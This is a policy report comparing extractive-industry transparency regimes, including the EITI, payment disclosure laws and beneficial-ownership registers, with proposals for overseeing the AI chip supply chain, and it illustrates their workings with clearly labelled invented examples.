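# Lessons from extractive-industry transparency regimes for compute supply chain oversight

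## What do these transparency regimes do, and what is there to oversee in compute?

Extractive-industry transparency regimes are laws and voluntary schemes under which oil, gas and mining companies, and often the governments they deal with, publish information about money and minerals. Governments, companies and campaigners have built them since the early 2000s to curb corruption and cut off a source of funding for wars. The best known is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a global reporting standard that countries join voluntarily.

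Compute oversight is a newer idea. Compute means the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is AI chips, which are specialised processors such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Some governments already restrict who may buy these chips, and researchers have proposed registers of who owns them and where they are.

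### Missing revenue and minerals that paid for wars

Countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer and more violent than their natural wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the resource curse. By the late 1990s, a growing body of research linked mismanaged oil, gas and mining wealth to poverty, conflict and corruption, according to EITI's (2023) account of its own origins.

Campaigners cited Angola most often. Human Rights Watch (2004) put the state's oil revenue from 1997 to 2002 at $17.8 billion, about 85% of all government revenue. It found that the government could not account for about $4.22 billion over the same period, equal to nearly a quarter of the oil revenue. Foreign oil companies knew what they had paid but kept the figures private. In December 1999 the campaign group Global Witness argued that this secrecy had helped Angola's elite to steal billions of dollars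 and had prolonged a civil war, and it called on the companies to "publish what they pay". If citizens knew, for example, that companies had paid the treasury $3 billion, they could ask why the budget showed only $2 billion.

Minerals also funded wars more directly, as armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised money from the trade in tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which campaigners and lawmakers called conflict minerals. Publishing tax payments does little to stop this, because the money never passes through a treasury. A buyer has to find out where the ore came from and who took money along the way, and sellers have reason to lie. A guide that EITI (2025) wrote with the consultancy Levin Sources lists illegal payments to armed groups and false statements of a mineral's origin among the risks for companies to look for.

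The regimes that grew out of these problems differ in who must report and to whom. Payment disclosure rules require oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they pay to governments. The EITI uses multi-stakeholder reporting, in which a national committee of government, companies and civil society oversees regular reports. Countries often hire an independent administrator to compare what companies say they paid with what the government says it received. Due diligence rules require companies that buy minerals to look for harms in their supply chains, try to reduce them and report on the result. Under the Kimberley Process, which Global Witness traces to its own campaign, governments certify each export of rough diamonds as free of conflict finance.

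Supporters disagreed from the start about whether disclosure should be compulsory. In June 2003 Publish What You Pay, a coalition of more than 120 groups, wanted stock-exchange and accounting rules to force companies to disclose. The British government instead launched the EITI, and Global Witness objected that the initiative only encouraged producer governments to open their books. Both approaches survived. EITI's *Countries* page now lists more than 50 implementing countries, including a few under suspension. The coalition is now called Resource Justice Network, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts its membership at over 1,000 organisations.

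### From publication to changed behaviour

Publishing data does not by itself recover money or disarm anyone. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes the steps that have to follow. Users notice the information an organisation produces, weigh it and act on it. The organisation then notices their response, weighs it and changes its own conduct. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this loop the action cycle. Any disclosure rule relies on it, whether or not its drafters considered it.

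They also distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. A policy has effects if people behave differently because of the information, and it is effective only if the new behaviour serves the policy's purpose. Their example is a nutrition label on a packet of cookies. Shoppers might ignore the label, in which case it has no effect. They might switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, which is an effect but does nothing for heart disease. The label is effective only if their overall diet becomes healthier. The distinction matters in mining, where a rule can change what companies buy without changing what armed groups earn.

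*Full Disclosure* presents restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County as its favourite success story. Since 1998 restaurants there have had to display in the window a letter grade, from A to C, from their latest inspection. Early studies found that high-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, and kitchens became cleaner. Fung and colleagues attribute this to how easily the grade fits into a decision people were already making. Diners care about the information, see it at the door when choosing where to eat, and understand it at a glance. Safety sheets for hazardous chemicals at work have been harder to use. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the sheets' contents, and many of those who did understand them could not easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

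The cycle can also fail because of the firms that disclose. American factories required to publish their toxic emissions sometimes reported sharp falls after changing how they estimated them, though pollution had not fallen by as much. Fung and colleagues therefore argue that disclosure doesn't remove the need for enforcement. Someone still has to catch firms that file late or falsely, and the penalties have to be large enough to deter them.

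Archon Fung and Stephen Kosack reviewed 66 studies of transparency and development and kept the 16 that rested on experiments. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance*, they judged 11 of the 16 initiatives successful. Success was more likely where people could choose between competing providers or where officials were willing to act. Sixteen experiments are weak support for a general rule, but the two conditions matter here because oil and mining often meet neither. Angolans, for example, cannot switch to another treasury, and the officials who would have to act on a payment report may be the ones who took the money.

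In the extractive industries, the third step, the ability to act, needs particular attention. Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* argues that the EITI's national committees cannot function effectively where governments constrain civil society. Participants at a 2025 workshop on mining and AI, summarised by Carayannis, Kane and colleagues (2025) in *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain*, thought that mining had plenty of transparency tools but too few means of enforcing them. As an example of a reader of disclosures with the power to act, they cited the International Monetary Fund, which had threatened to suspend a $300 million loan to the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the government had not disclosed a contract. Even the EITI's leadership has shifted its emphasis. Its executive director, Mark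 Robinson, describes the priority as helping countries to use their data as well as to publish more of it.

The action cycle provides four questions to ask about every regime, from the payment laws to the diamond certificates: whether anyone produces accurate information, who reads it, whether those readers can act on it, and whether the company or government changes its behavior in the way the rule intended. A regime that produces accurate information for readers who can't act on it will accumulate records but have little other effect.

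### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Writers on AI policy usually compare compute with nuclear technology. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, prefer to compare it with oil, partly because private companies develop chips and many people use them for many purposes. Both comparisons depend on how the hardware is made and who handles it.

An AI chip starts as a design. The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about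 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML, makes.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed data to the logic die fast enough, and three firms supply it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic die and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC also has essentially all of the CoWoS capacity, Epoch AI notes. The foundry typically makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

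Some of these stages are more useful to an overseer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into phones, laptops and other products. A count of packaged units or memory stacks sold would therefore reveal much more about AI than a count of wafers leaving a foundry. Epoch inferred the chip counts behind these figures from revenue and assumed prices, because companies report revenue by business segment and not by chip.

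After packaging, server makers mount the chips in machines, often eight to a machine. Many more firms can do this than can fabricate or package chips. The servers may then pass through distributors and resellers. Many go to cloud companies, which rent out computing power remotely. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business, and most AI developers rent chips instead of owning them. The last stage is the data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network connections. The chips' owner, the data centre's operator and the developer whose model is running may be three separate companies, so a record of one can omit the other two.

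### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can oversee compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and the group did not agree on which policies would be desirable. They base their case for feasibility on four properties of compute.

Compute is *detectable* because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place, and they draw a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023. That is 2,500 machines of eight chips each, which at 10.2 kilowatts per machine draw about 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Operators have to apply for permits and grid connections, and satellites can see the buildings. Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined operator could build underground or inside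 another industrial site. They add that most large data centres hold ordinary computing equipment, so finding a building does not show whether anyone is training AI in it.

Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip can also do only so much work at once. By contrast, anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and its author cannot withdraw the copies.

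Compute is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this when it required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at the second threshold could train a model at the first in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, though in practice it would take somewhat longer. A regulator with a list of clusters and their sizes can therefore estimate roughly who could train a model of a given size, and how quickly.

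Finally, the supply chain is *concentrated*. A handful of firms design the chips, three make the memory, one does nearly all the advanced fabrication and packaging, and one makes the key machines. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could change, citing China's progress towards producing its own advanced chips.

These properties describe what is possible in principle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying a chip's location, verifying what a chip is computing and mapping the supply chain among the unsolved technical problems. Counting chips in a room is easy, but it is much harder to be sure that they are still there a year after the sale. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and some specialised models need little compute.

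### What compute oversight would be for

People want to track compute for several purposes, which require different information. The most immediate is export control. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it has since revised the rules. Officials enforcing such rules need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a chip, because breaches typically happen after a lawful first sale.

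Regulators may also want to know who is able to train the largest models. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, starts from the hope that tracking chips would identify those people, so that someone could check whether they use the chips safely. Records of chip ownership would not be enough, because most developers rent their chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore pairs a register of what chipmakers produce and sell with identity checks on the customers of large cloud services.

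An international agreement to limit AI development would need figures that a rival state could believe. Governments would have to look for undeclared chips as well as count declared ones, so the proposed agreement would also monitor the materials and machines used to make chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines nuclear and chemical weapons inspection and financial regulation as precedents, and finds limits in each. Financial rules, for instance, work through banks, but a company that runs chips on its own premises may not deal with any intermediary.

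Electricity use is another subject for oversight. Sastry and colleagues suggest that accurate data on compute use would help to weigh AI's environmental harm against its benefits. Participants at the 2025 workshop reported by Carayannis and colleagues said that policymakers in Virginia lacked clear benchmarks for how much energy AI needs. The audience for this information is residents, local officials and electricity customers.

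Of these purposes, only energy reporting is meant mainly for the public. An export-control officer, an AI regulator or a treaty inspector needs the information in confidence, and may need it kept from everyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government file of strategically and commercially sensitive compute data could become a prime target for espionage. The EITI and the payment laws were built on the opposite assumption, that figures become useful once journalists and citizens can see them. A compute company could report fully to a regulator and publish nothing. The regulator would have far more power to act than the journalists and citizens who read extractive-industry reports, but outsiders could not tell whether it had used that power.

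## Did publishing payments change what companies and governments did?

Between 2010 and 2014 the United States, the European Union and Canada passed laws requiring extractive companies to disclose their payments to governments, as campaigners had wanted from the start. These laws also cover payments to governments that have never joined the EITI.

### What a company has to publish

The American duty to publish payments comes from section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to write the detailed rule. A court struck down the first version, and Congress overturned the second. The third, *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), gave companies whose financial year ends in December until 30 September 2024 to submit their first report.

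The EU passed two directives in 2013, which member states then turned into national law. According to *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment* (Rauter 2020), Norway, which follows the EU's single-market rules, first required disclosure for financial years beginning in January 2014. Britain and France followed in 2015 and most other countries in 2016. Canada's Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act came into force in June 2015.

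All three regimes cover taxes, royalties, licence fees, bonuses, dividends and payments for infrastructure such as roads. They also cover production entitlements, the share of the oil or gas that a government takes in kind, which companies report at its monetary value. The regimes differ mainly in who must report and how finely companies must break down the figures.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
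|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that file annual reports with the SEC, except most small and newly public ones | Listed companies and large unlisted ones | Companies listed in Canada, and unlisted ones with a Canadian presence that pass two of three tests: C$20 million in assets, C$40 million in revenue, 250 employees |
| Threshold | $100,000 | €100,000 | C$100,000 |
| What counts as a project | All extraction of one resource by one method in one province or state | Work under a single contract, licence or lease | Work under a single contract, licence or lease |

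The American rule adds fewer reports than its scope suggests. The SEC counted 678 companies that the rule might affect. Of these, it exempted 252 as small or newly public, assumed that 177 already reported in Europe or Canada, and judged 12 too inactive to have anything to report. That left 237 to bear the rule's full cost.

The definition of a project caused the most argument. The SEC had defined a project by contract until Congress rejected that rule, and it then chose a broader definition. Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented, objecting that companies could now combine payments to the point of obscuring information crucial to fighting corruption (SEC, 2020).

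### One mine in an invented filing

Suppose a company called Northbank runs three gold mines in an imaginary country. Two of them, Red Hill and Long Lake, are in Eastern Province, and the third is in the west. The law sets a royalty of 5% of sales and promises a tenth of each mine's royalty to the surrounding district. The mines ministry reports that Red Hill sold $200 million of gold last year, so it owed $10 million in royalties.

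Filings under the European rules list each mine's licence separately, and Red Hill's entry shows a royalty of $6 million. A local journalist can calculate that this is $4 million short and ask why. The journalist can also check whether the district council's accounts show its 10% share, $600,000.

Under the American rule, Northbank may report its payments for Red Hill and Long Lake as one total, because the two mines share a resource, a method and a province. If Long Lake paid $14 million, the report shows only the combined $20 million. To find the gap, the journalist also needs sales figures for Long Lake, and even then can't tell which mine underpaid.

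A national total is even less useful. Suppose Northbank paid the country $100 million, including income tax on all three mines. Income tax depends on costs that outsiders can't see, so nobody in the district can work out what the total should have been. An ordinary change in the gold price would also move the total by more than $4 million.

Even with the most detailed filing, the journalist has to find the royalty rate and the sales figure elsewhere, and the shortfall may have an innocent explanation. Companies report payments for the year in which they make them, so a royalty on December's gold that Northbank pays in January belongs in the next year's filing. The contract may also grant a lower rate for the first few years. Still, unlike a national total, the filing gives the journalist a specific question to ask the company and the ministry.

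### What investors expected disclosure to cost

Very few oil and gas companies published their payments voluntarily. Healy and Serafeim (2015), in *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments*, interpreted this as evidence that managers believed disclosure had private costs. They also found that share prices fell when regulators announced that disclosure would become mandatory.

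Johannesen and Larsen (2016), in *The power of financial transparency*, measured the fall in share prices in Europe. They collected daily prices for 3,642 extractive companies, of which 1,978 were listed on a European exchange and so came under the new rules. They chose four dates on which the law moved forward: the European Parliament's endorsement on 8 March 2011, a compromise between the EU's institutions on 9 April 2013, and the two final votes in June and October of that year. For each date they added up four days of abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the actual change in a share's price minus the change expected without the news.

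The size of the effect depends on the benchmark used to set that expectation. The European-listed companies lost 4.6% relative to a world stock index at the first date and 5.1% at the second. Allowing for each share's usual sensitivity to the index raised both losses to 6.0%. The losses were only 2.3% and 2.5% relative to extractive companies listed outside Europe. Prices barely reacted to the final votes, perhaps because investors already expected the outcome.

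The smaller estimates are probably safer, because a comparison with the world index also picks up any news about oil or metal prices in the same four days. Johannesen and Larsen suggest these estimates might be too small, because investors may have expected other countries to copy Europe, which would have pulled down the comparison shares too.

The cost of preparing the reports can't explain losses of this size, since the British tax authority put that cost at about $0.3 million per company. Johannesen and Larsen think the most plausible explanation is that investors expected companies to lose profits they had been making from tax evasion. But prices would also have fallen if investors feared that rivals would learn commercial secrets, or that governments would give licences to companies with no duty to report.

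### Higher payments and fewer new projects

Rauter studied what companies did once the rules applied. Companies' own reports did not exist before the law, so Rauter looked for changes using 2010 to 2016 figures from the EITI reports of 13 host countries, including Ghana, Iraq, Myanmar and Zambia.

The study relies on the staggered start of the laws. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, had to disclose from 2014 and Shell from 2015, while the American company Chevron did not have to in those years. Rauter compared the change in payments by companies that had to disclose with the change in payments by companies that didn't, where both extracted the same kind of resource in the same country and year. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups, such as a fall in the oil price or a new tax in the host country. It assumes that the two groups' payments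 would have changed in parallel without the law. Their payments had followed similar paths before it, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

Disclosing companies' payments, measured against company size, rose by about 12% relative to those of the other companies. The sample has 769 observations, each covering one company's payments to one government in one year.

The rise was largest where bad publicity was the biggest threat. It was roughly 20% among companies that campaign groups had already targeted, while Rauter found no reliable change among the rest. It was roughly 30% in countries that rank in the most corrupt quarter of the world, against 9% elsewhere. These differences are less certain than the overall figure because each subgroup contains only some of the 769 observations. A newer study of a different law also points to publicity. An EU directive requires large multinationals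 in every industry to publish key financial data, country by country, from 2026. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, found that companies under heavier media scrutiny raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points after the announcement, before the duty began.

Capital spending by the companies in Rauter's study also fell by 28% in each host country, relative to companies with no duty to disclose. Rauter argues that higher payments make some projects unprofitable, and that the easiest response is not to start them. A host government may therefore collect more from existing mines and wells now but less later, unless rivals open the ones these companies don't. Rauter's design can't show which effect is larger.

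### Publishing facts that were already public

The 12% result is puzzling because EITI reports in all 13 countries already gave each company's payments to the government. The new laws added a breakdown by project and type of payment, and put all of a company's payments to governments worldwide in one report. It isn't obvious that this extra detail and convenience would change how companies behave.

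Evidence from American mines suggests that where information is published matters. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) examines section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports. Congress passed it after a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal mine inspectorate had posted the same violations on its website since 2000, so the law changed only where they appeared. But the website ranked only about 54,500th among American sites, and its database was organised by mine, so outsiders could not easily work out a company's overall record.

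The duty applied to 151 companies. Mines with other owners faced the same inspectors and safety law, so Christensen and colleagues used them for comparison. Relative to those mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The fall in injuries matters more because a company can reduce violations by attending to whatever inspectors look for without making the mine much safer. These gains came with lower output per hour at coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

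Christensen and colleagues tested whether public anger over the disaster might have pushed large, well-known companies to improve anyway. They looked at a 2006 law that Congress had also passed after fatal accidents, but which applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in the same way, and their records had followed similar paths from 2000 until the new duty began.

Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. When an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the owner has four business days to file a separate notice with the SEC. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after these notices. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly to these notices than to violations that appeared only on the inspectorate's website.

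Payment reports lack two advantages of safety records. Government inspectors produce safety records, whereas a payment report is the company's own account, and the American rule does not require an audit. Investors also see safety records in documents they already read, whereas Rauter found that about 97% of disclosing companies published their payments in a report separate from their annual filings. The mine-safety results therefore suggest that prominent disclosure can change conduct, but they are weaker evidence that payment reports in their usual form will.

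### Licences lost to rivals

According to Topal and Toledano's *Why the Extractive Industry Should Support Mandatory Transparency*, companies opposed the American law mostly because they feared a competitive disadvantage. The SEC can bind only the companies that report to it. A disclosing company that expects to pay more cannot afford to bid as much for a licence, and an official who dislikes publicity may prefer a bidder that publishes nothing.

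Rauter's evidence supports the objection. In 36 auctions of African oil and gas blocks, disclosing companies became about 10 percentage points less likely to bid once the rules applied to them. The total number of bids stayed the same, so other companies must have taken their place. In a larger set of 1,250 African licences, disclosing companies also won fewer than before, though that estimate is of borderline statistical significance.

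Host countries may lose from this as well. Before the laws, the companies that later had to disclose got more oil or gas out of each well than other companies did. When a typical stake in a block passed to a company with no duty to report, output per well fell by about 3.5% compared with transfers to disclosing companies. The companies with no duty to report did not raise their payments to governments either.

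In December 2020 the SEC acknowledged that disclosure could harm companies, but it knew of no evidence that companies reporting in Europe or Canada had suffered significantly, and the companies that complained had supplied none. Rauter's paper, dated August of that year, is such evidence, though it may overstate the damage. The 28% fall in investment is the gap between companies that had to disclose and companies that did not. Rauter found that companies without the duty were investing more while the others cut back, so the disclosing companies' own cut must have been smaller than 28%. The bidding result is also based on only 31 companies.

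Supporters of disclosure reply that wider coverage would remove the disadvantage. Rauter agrees, and attributes the disadvantage to uneven application of the rules rather than to disclosure itself. Some companies have made the same case. The French oil company Total told the SEC in February 2020 that American reporting should "restore a level playing field" among large listed companies. The American rule has since formally narrowed the gap, but Rauter's data end in 2018, so they cannot show whether disclosing companies regained licences.

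State-owned companies from Russia and China, which congressional opponents of the American rule named as its likely winners, can stay outside it if they don't report to the SEC. Even if the rule covered every company, it would only keep companies from losing business to rivals. Higher payments could still make a poor oilfield unprofitable for every company that has to pay them.

### Bribes, budgets and the people who read the filings

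Rauter could not observe bribes. Companies report royalties and taxes, so a bribe can show up in a filing only indirectly, as an official payment that looks too low. Companies may have paid governments 12% more because they stopped bribing officials and lost the discounts the bribes had bought. Or they may never have bribed anyone, but stopped using legal ways of avoiding payments that would look bad once published. Rauter acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

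The rise in payments came mainly from companies that owed a large share of their money as royalties, licence fees and bonuses. Officials have some discretion over these, while tax law fixes corporate income tax by formula. This is some evidence that companies had been getting corrupt discounts, but a skilled negotiator could also have won a legal discount on the same payments.

The evidence on governments is weaker. Rauter's figures cover the money only until it reaches the state, and higher royalties don't make it harder for officials to steal. The SEC reviewed the wider research on transparency in the extractive industries, much of it about the EITI, and called the evidence on corruption and other social outcomes inconclusive.

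The American branch of Publish What You Pay told the SEC that citizens in Ghana, Indonesia and Mozambique had used reports filed under the European rules to hold companies and governments to account. The SEC mentions these cases without describing them, so they are weak evidence that anyone recovered money or lost office. Global Witness published a handbook in 2018 on spotting suspiciously low payments and has trained journalists and activists in several parts of the world to use it. Rauter's findings on publicity suggest that people who read the filings can influence companies without exposing anyone, because a company that expects scrutiny may raise its payments in advance.

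The local effects of prosecuting bribery are better documented than those of publishing payments. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for companies to bribe foreign officials, and American authorities began to enforce it more aggressively in the mid-2000s. *Reversing the Resource Curse* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) found that economic activity, measured by the brightness of lights at night seen from space, then rose by 14% in African communities within 10 kilometres of extraction sites. Rauter left the question of whether payment disclosure makes people in host countries better off to future research.

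## What did the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative achieve?

The American, European and Canadian payment laws bind a company because of where it lists its shares or does business. The EITI instead works through the country that owns the oil or ore. Once that country's government joins, every company that makes significant payments there is supposed to report, including the Russian and Chinese state-owned firms that can stay outside the American rule. The EITI's weakness is that governments join voluntarily and can leave.

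### Joining, reporting and scoring

A government first announces that it will implement the standard. It then writes a work plan and sets up a national committee, known as a multi-stakeholder group, before applying to become a member. The economist Paul Fenton Villar (2022), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, cites an average of 17 months between the announcement and formal candidacy.

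The committee sets the country's goals for the process. In many countries it gave campaigners one of their first chances to discuss oil and mining directly with ministers and companies. Critics say that some governments pick friendly groups to represent civil society, or invite other groups too late to influence the agenda.

A new member has 18 months to publish its first data. After that, EITI (2025) sets a rolling deadline of about two years, so figures for 2023 were due by the end of 2025. The international Board, whose 20 members come from governments, companies and civil society, suspends a country that misses the deadline and expels it if the suspension lasts more than a year. Kaieteur News (2023) reported that the Board suspended Guyana in 2023 because it had not published its 2020 report by December 2022. Guyana's natural resources minister appealed.

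The EITI periodically assesses countries through a process called Validation. Assessors score each requirement from 0, if the country has done nothing, to 100, if it has done everything the standard requires and encourages. They average these scores within three components: stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact. Each component counts for a third of the total, however many requirements it contains. A country can earn up to three extra points for using the EITI to fight corruption, raise revenue or serve similar priorities. A total below 50 can lead to suspension. A country that scores 80 or more has four to five years before its next Validation.

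Liberia scored 80 in its EITI assessment in July 2026, earning a "very good" rating, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026). Its components averaged about 79, and one extra point brought it to 80. Without that point, it would have been rated "good" and reassessed about a year sooner. The assessors praised its data portal, local-language materials and simplified contract summaries, but found inconsistent production and revenue figures and patchy disclosure of who owns the companies.

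A good score means that a country publishes what the standard requires and lets its committee work. It does not measure corruption or how the country is governed. Burkina Faso scored 75.5 after two coups in 2022, with its constitution suspended and the army in power. According to Mines Actu, the Board credited the country's progress before the coups and its efforts to keep reporting afterwards, but expressed serious concerns.

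The Board suspends any country that scores "poor" or worse on the engagement of its government, companies or civil society, whatever its total score. Until June 2025, a country that only partly met one of these requirements also faced suspension. Now it receives a list of corrections and a deadline, according to an EITI explainer. The change may suit a fragile state that is trying to improve, but it also gives more time to a government that is harassing its critics.

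### A gap of $8 million

The EITI's original task was to match company payments against government receipts, which is called reconciliation. Suppose three companies extract oil and gold in a country. Each sends an independent administrator a list of last year's payments, and the ministries send a list of their receipts.

| | Company reports | Government reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastgold | $60 million | $57 million | $3 million |
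| Delta Oil | $30 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Hillside | $10 million | $10 million | none |
| Total | $100 million | $92 million | $8 million |

The administrator asks both sides for receipts. Eastgold paid $3 million in royalties on 30 December and the treasury recorded the payment in January, so nothing is missing. Delta paid $2 million in port fees to a district council, and the ministry had left out the council's accounts. That discrepancy is innocent too, but it means the ministry did not know what the district was earning.

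The last $3 million is a bonus that Delta paid for a drilling licence. Delta has a bank receipt, but the ministry has no record of the payment. An official may have diverted the money, or a clerk may have credited it to the wrong account. An investigator can now start with a company, a date and an account number. The administrator has to work company by company because errors can cancel out in a total. If the treasury had counted another $3 million payment twice, the total would not have shown that the bonus was missing.

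Hillside is the worst of the three cases, even though its figures match to the dollar. An official sold the gold licence for $10 million, without an auction, to a company that the official's brother secretly owns. A rival would have paid $50 million. The government and the company both truthfully report $10 million, because that is what the company paid. The country has lost $40 million, five times the gap that the administrator spent weeks explaining.

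Several other frauds leave no gap between the payments companies declare and the receipts governments report. A mine can sell its gold cheaply to a sister company abroad and pay royalties on the low price, or inflate its costs to reduce its income tax, and the treasury still receives exactly what the company declares. Smuggled ore and bribes paid into private accounts appear on neither list. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, point out that corruption is also common when officials award contracts and when they spend the revenue, two stages to which the EITI gave less attention.

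Reconciliation nevertheless exposed a $350,000 fraud in Mozambique in 2020 and $5 billion in discrepancies in Nigeria as early as 2009.

### From what companies paid to what they owed

The standard has since grown to cover many of the frauds that matching company payments to government receipts misses. *From resources to revenues* (2026), a report EITI commissioned from a consultancy, describes the change as a move from checking that the two match to asking whether companies paid what they should have.

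Contracts are the most direct way to answer that, because they contain the royalty rate, the tax breaks and the state's share. The EITI first encouraged countries to publish them in 2013 and made publication compulsory for new contracts from 2021. By then 35 countries were publishing contracts, rising to 41 by 2024. In the Republic of the Congo, analysts combined published contracts with data on production, costs and oil sales, and found that the government's share of income from major oil projects had fallen from about 60% to under 30% between 2013 and 2019. Changes in the fiscal terms had caused the fall, so a reconciliation would have missed it.

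Coverage remains incomplete even where large government revenues are at stake. The Simandou iron ore mine in Guinea may bring the government $1–2 billion a year, compared with a current annual budget of $3.5 billion. When the EITI commissioned a public forecast in 2025, the modellers had to rely on what investors had disclosed, because Guinea had not published key contracts.

The standard came to cover state-owned companies because they often receive the state's share of the oil, sell it and pass on the proceeds. Money can go missing between the company and the treasury even when every private firm has paid in full. Members must now disclose these companies' accounts and their terms of sale.

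Some national committees estimate smuggling by comparing the exports their country records with the imports from it that other countries record, which statisticians call the mirror method. Burkina Faso's committee used it to estimate that smugglers took $4.9 billion of minerals out of the country between 2012 and 2021, including more than $3 billion of gold. Liberian campaigners found a discrepancy of $2.7 billion, while Liberia's government collected about $152 million from the whole sector in 2023. Mirror figures are rough because shipping costs and wrongly recorded origins also create differences, but they cover goods that no company has declared.

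More disclosure also means more to check, so the EITI now lets committees reconcile only the riskiest payments each year, such as large bonuses or oil that the state takes in kind. It recommends publishing the risk assessment so that outsiders can see which payments were not reconciled.

### The person behind the company

In the invented example, publishing the contract would reveal Hillside's low price but not the reason for it. The licence register would list Hillside, and Hillside's filings might list a parent company abroad. The brother is the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named in the paperwork. The EITI piloted the disclosure of beneficial owners in 2016 and made it mandatory in 2020.

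A declaration is useful only if somebody compares it with other records. In Colombia, the EITI and the campaign group Directorio Legislativo built a tool that uses ownership data to flag risky licences. When Nigeria adopted the tool, it produced more than 500 warnings, each a reason to look further. Armenia and Ghana set up ownership registers for their whole economies, not just mining.

Open Ownership, a non-profit organisation that helps governments publish ownership data, has collected what users of the data learned. *Lessons for an accountable transition* first recommends that the law require disclosure, because voluntary declarations leave out the owners who most want to hide. It then recommends reliable identification numbers. Without them, a register is hard to match against lists of politicians or licence holders, because two people can share a name and clerks can spell one company's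 name in different ways.

How much ownership data an official needs depends on the job. To screen a single applicant, a licensing office needs a declaration of all that applicant's owners. To detect one person behind five rival bids, it needs to search the whole register or download it in bulk, preferably with past owners included. Owners also use companies in several countries, so even a complete national register can trace ownership to a foreign firm and have no information about that firm. Commodity traders often get lighter scrutiny than the mines they buy from, despite the sums they handle.

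Ownership disclosure by listed companies is a further gap. The 2023 standard encourages committees to review whether stock-exchange filings give reliable ownership information. But it requires no action if the filings are unreliable, according to Open Ownership's *2023 EITI Standard*, and exchanges vary widely in what they make available.

Sellers of AI chips have a similar problem. An exporter who checks only the name on the order can sell to a newly formed company without learning that export rules bar its owner.

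### Money found and money recovered

The strongest case for the EITI comes from Ghana. In 2020 the government planned to sell part of its future gold royalties through a state-owned company, Agyapa, at a valuation of $500–750 million. A model commissioned by the EITI put the value as high as $1.5 billion. The finding contributed to a public debate, and in 2021 the president suspended the deal. The EITI estimates that this preserved $270–300 million, though that figure partly reflects the later rise in the gold price. Still, the suspension came after the analysis and was consistent with its findings.

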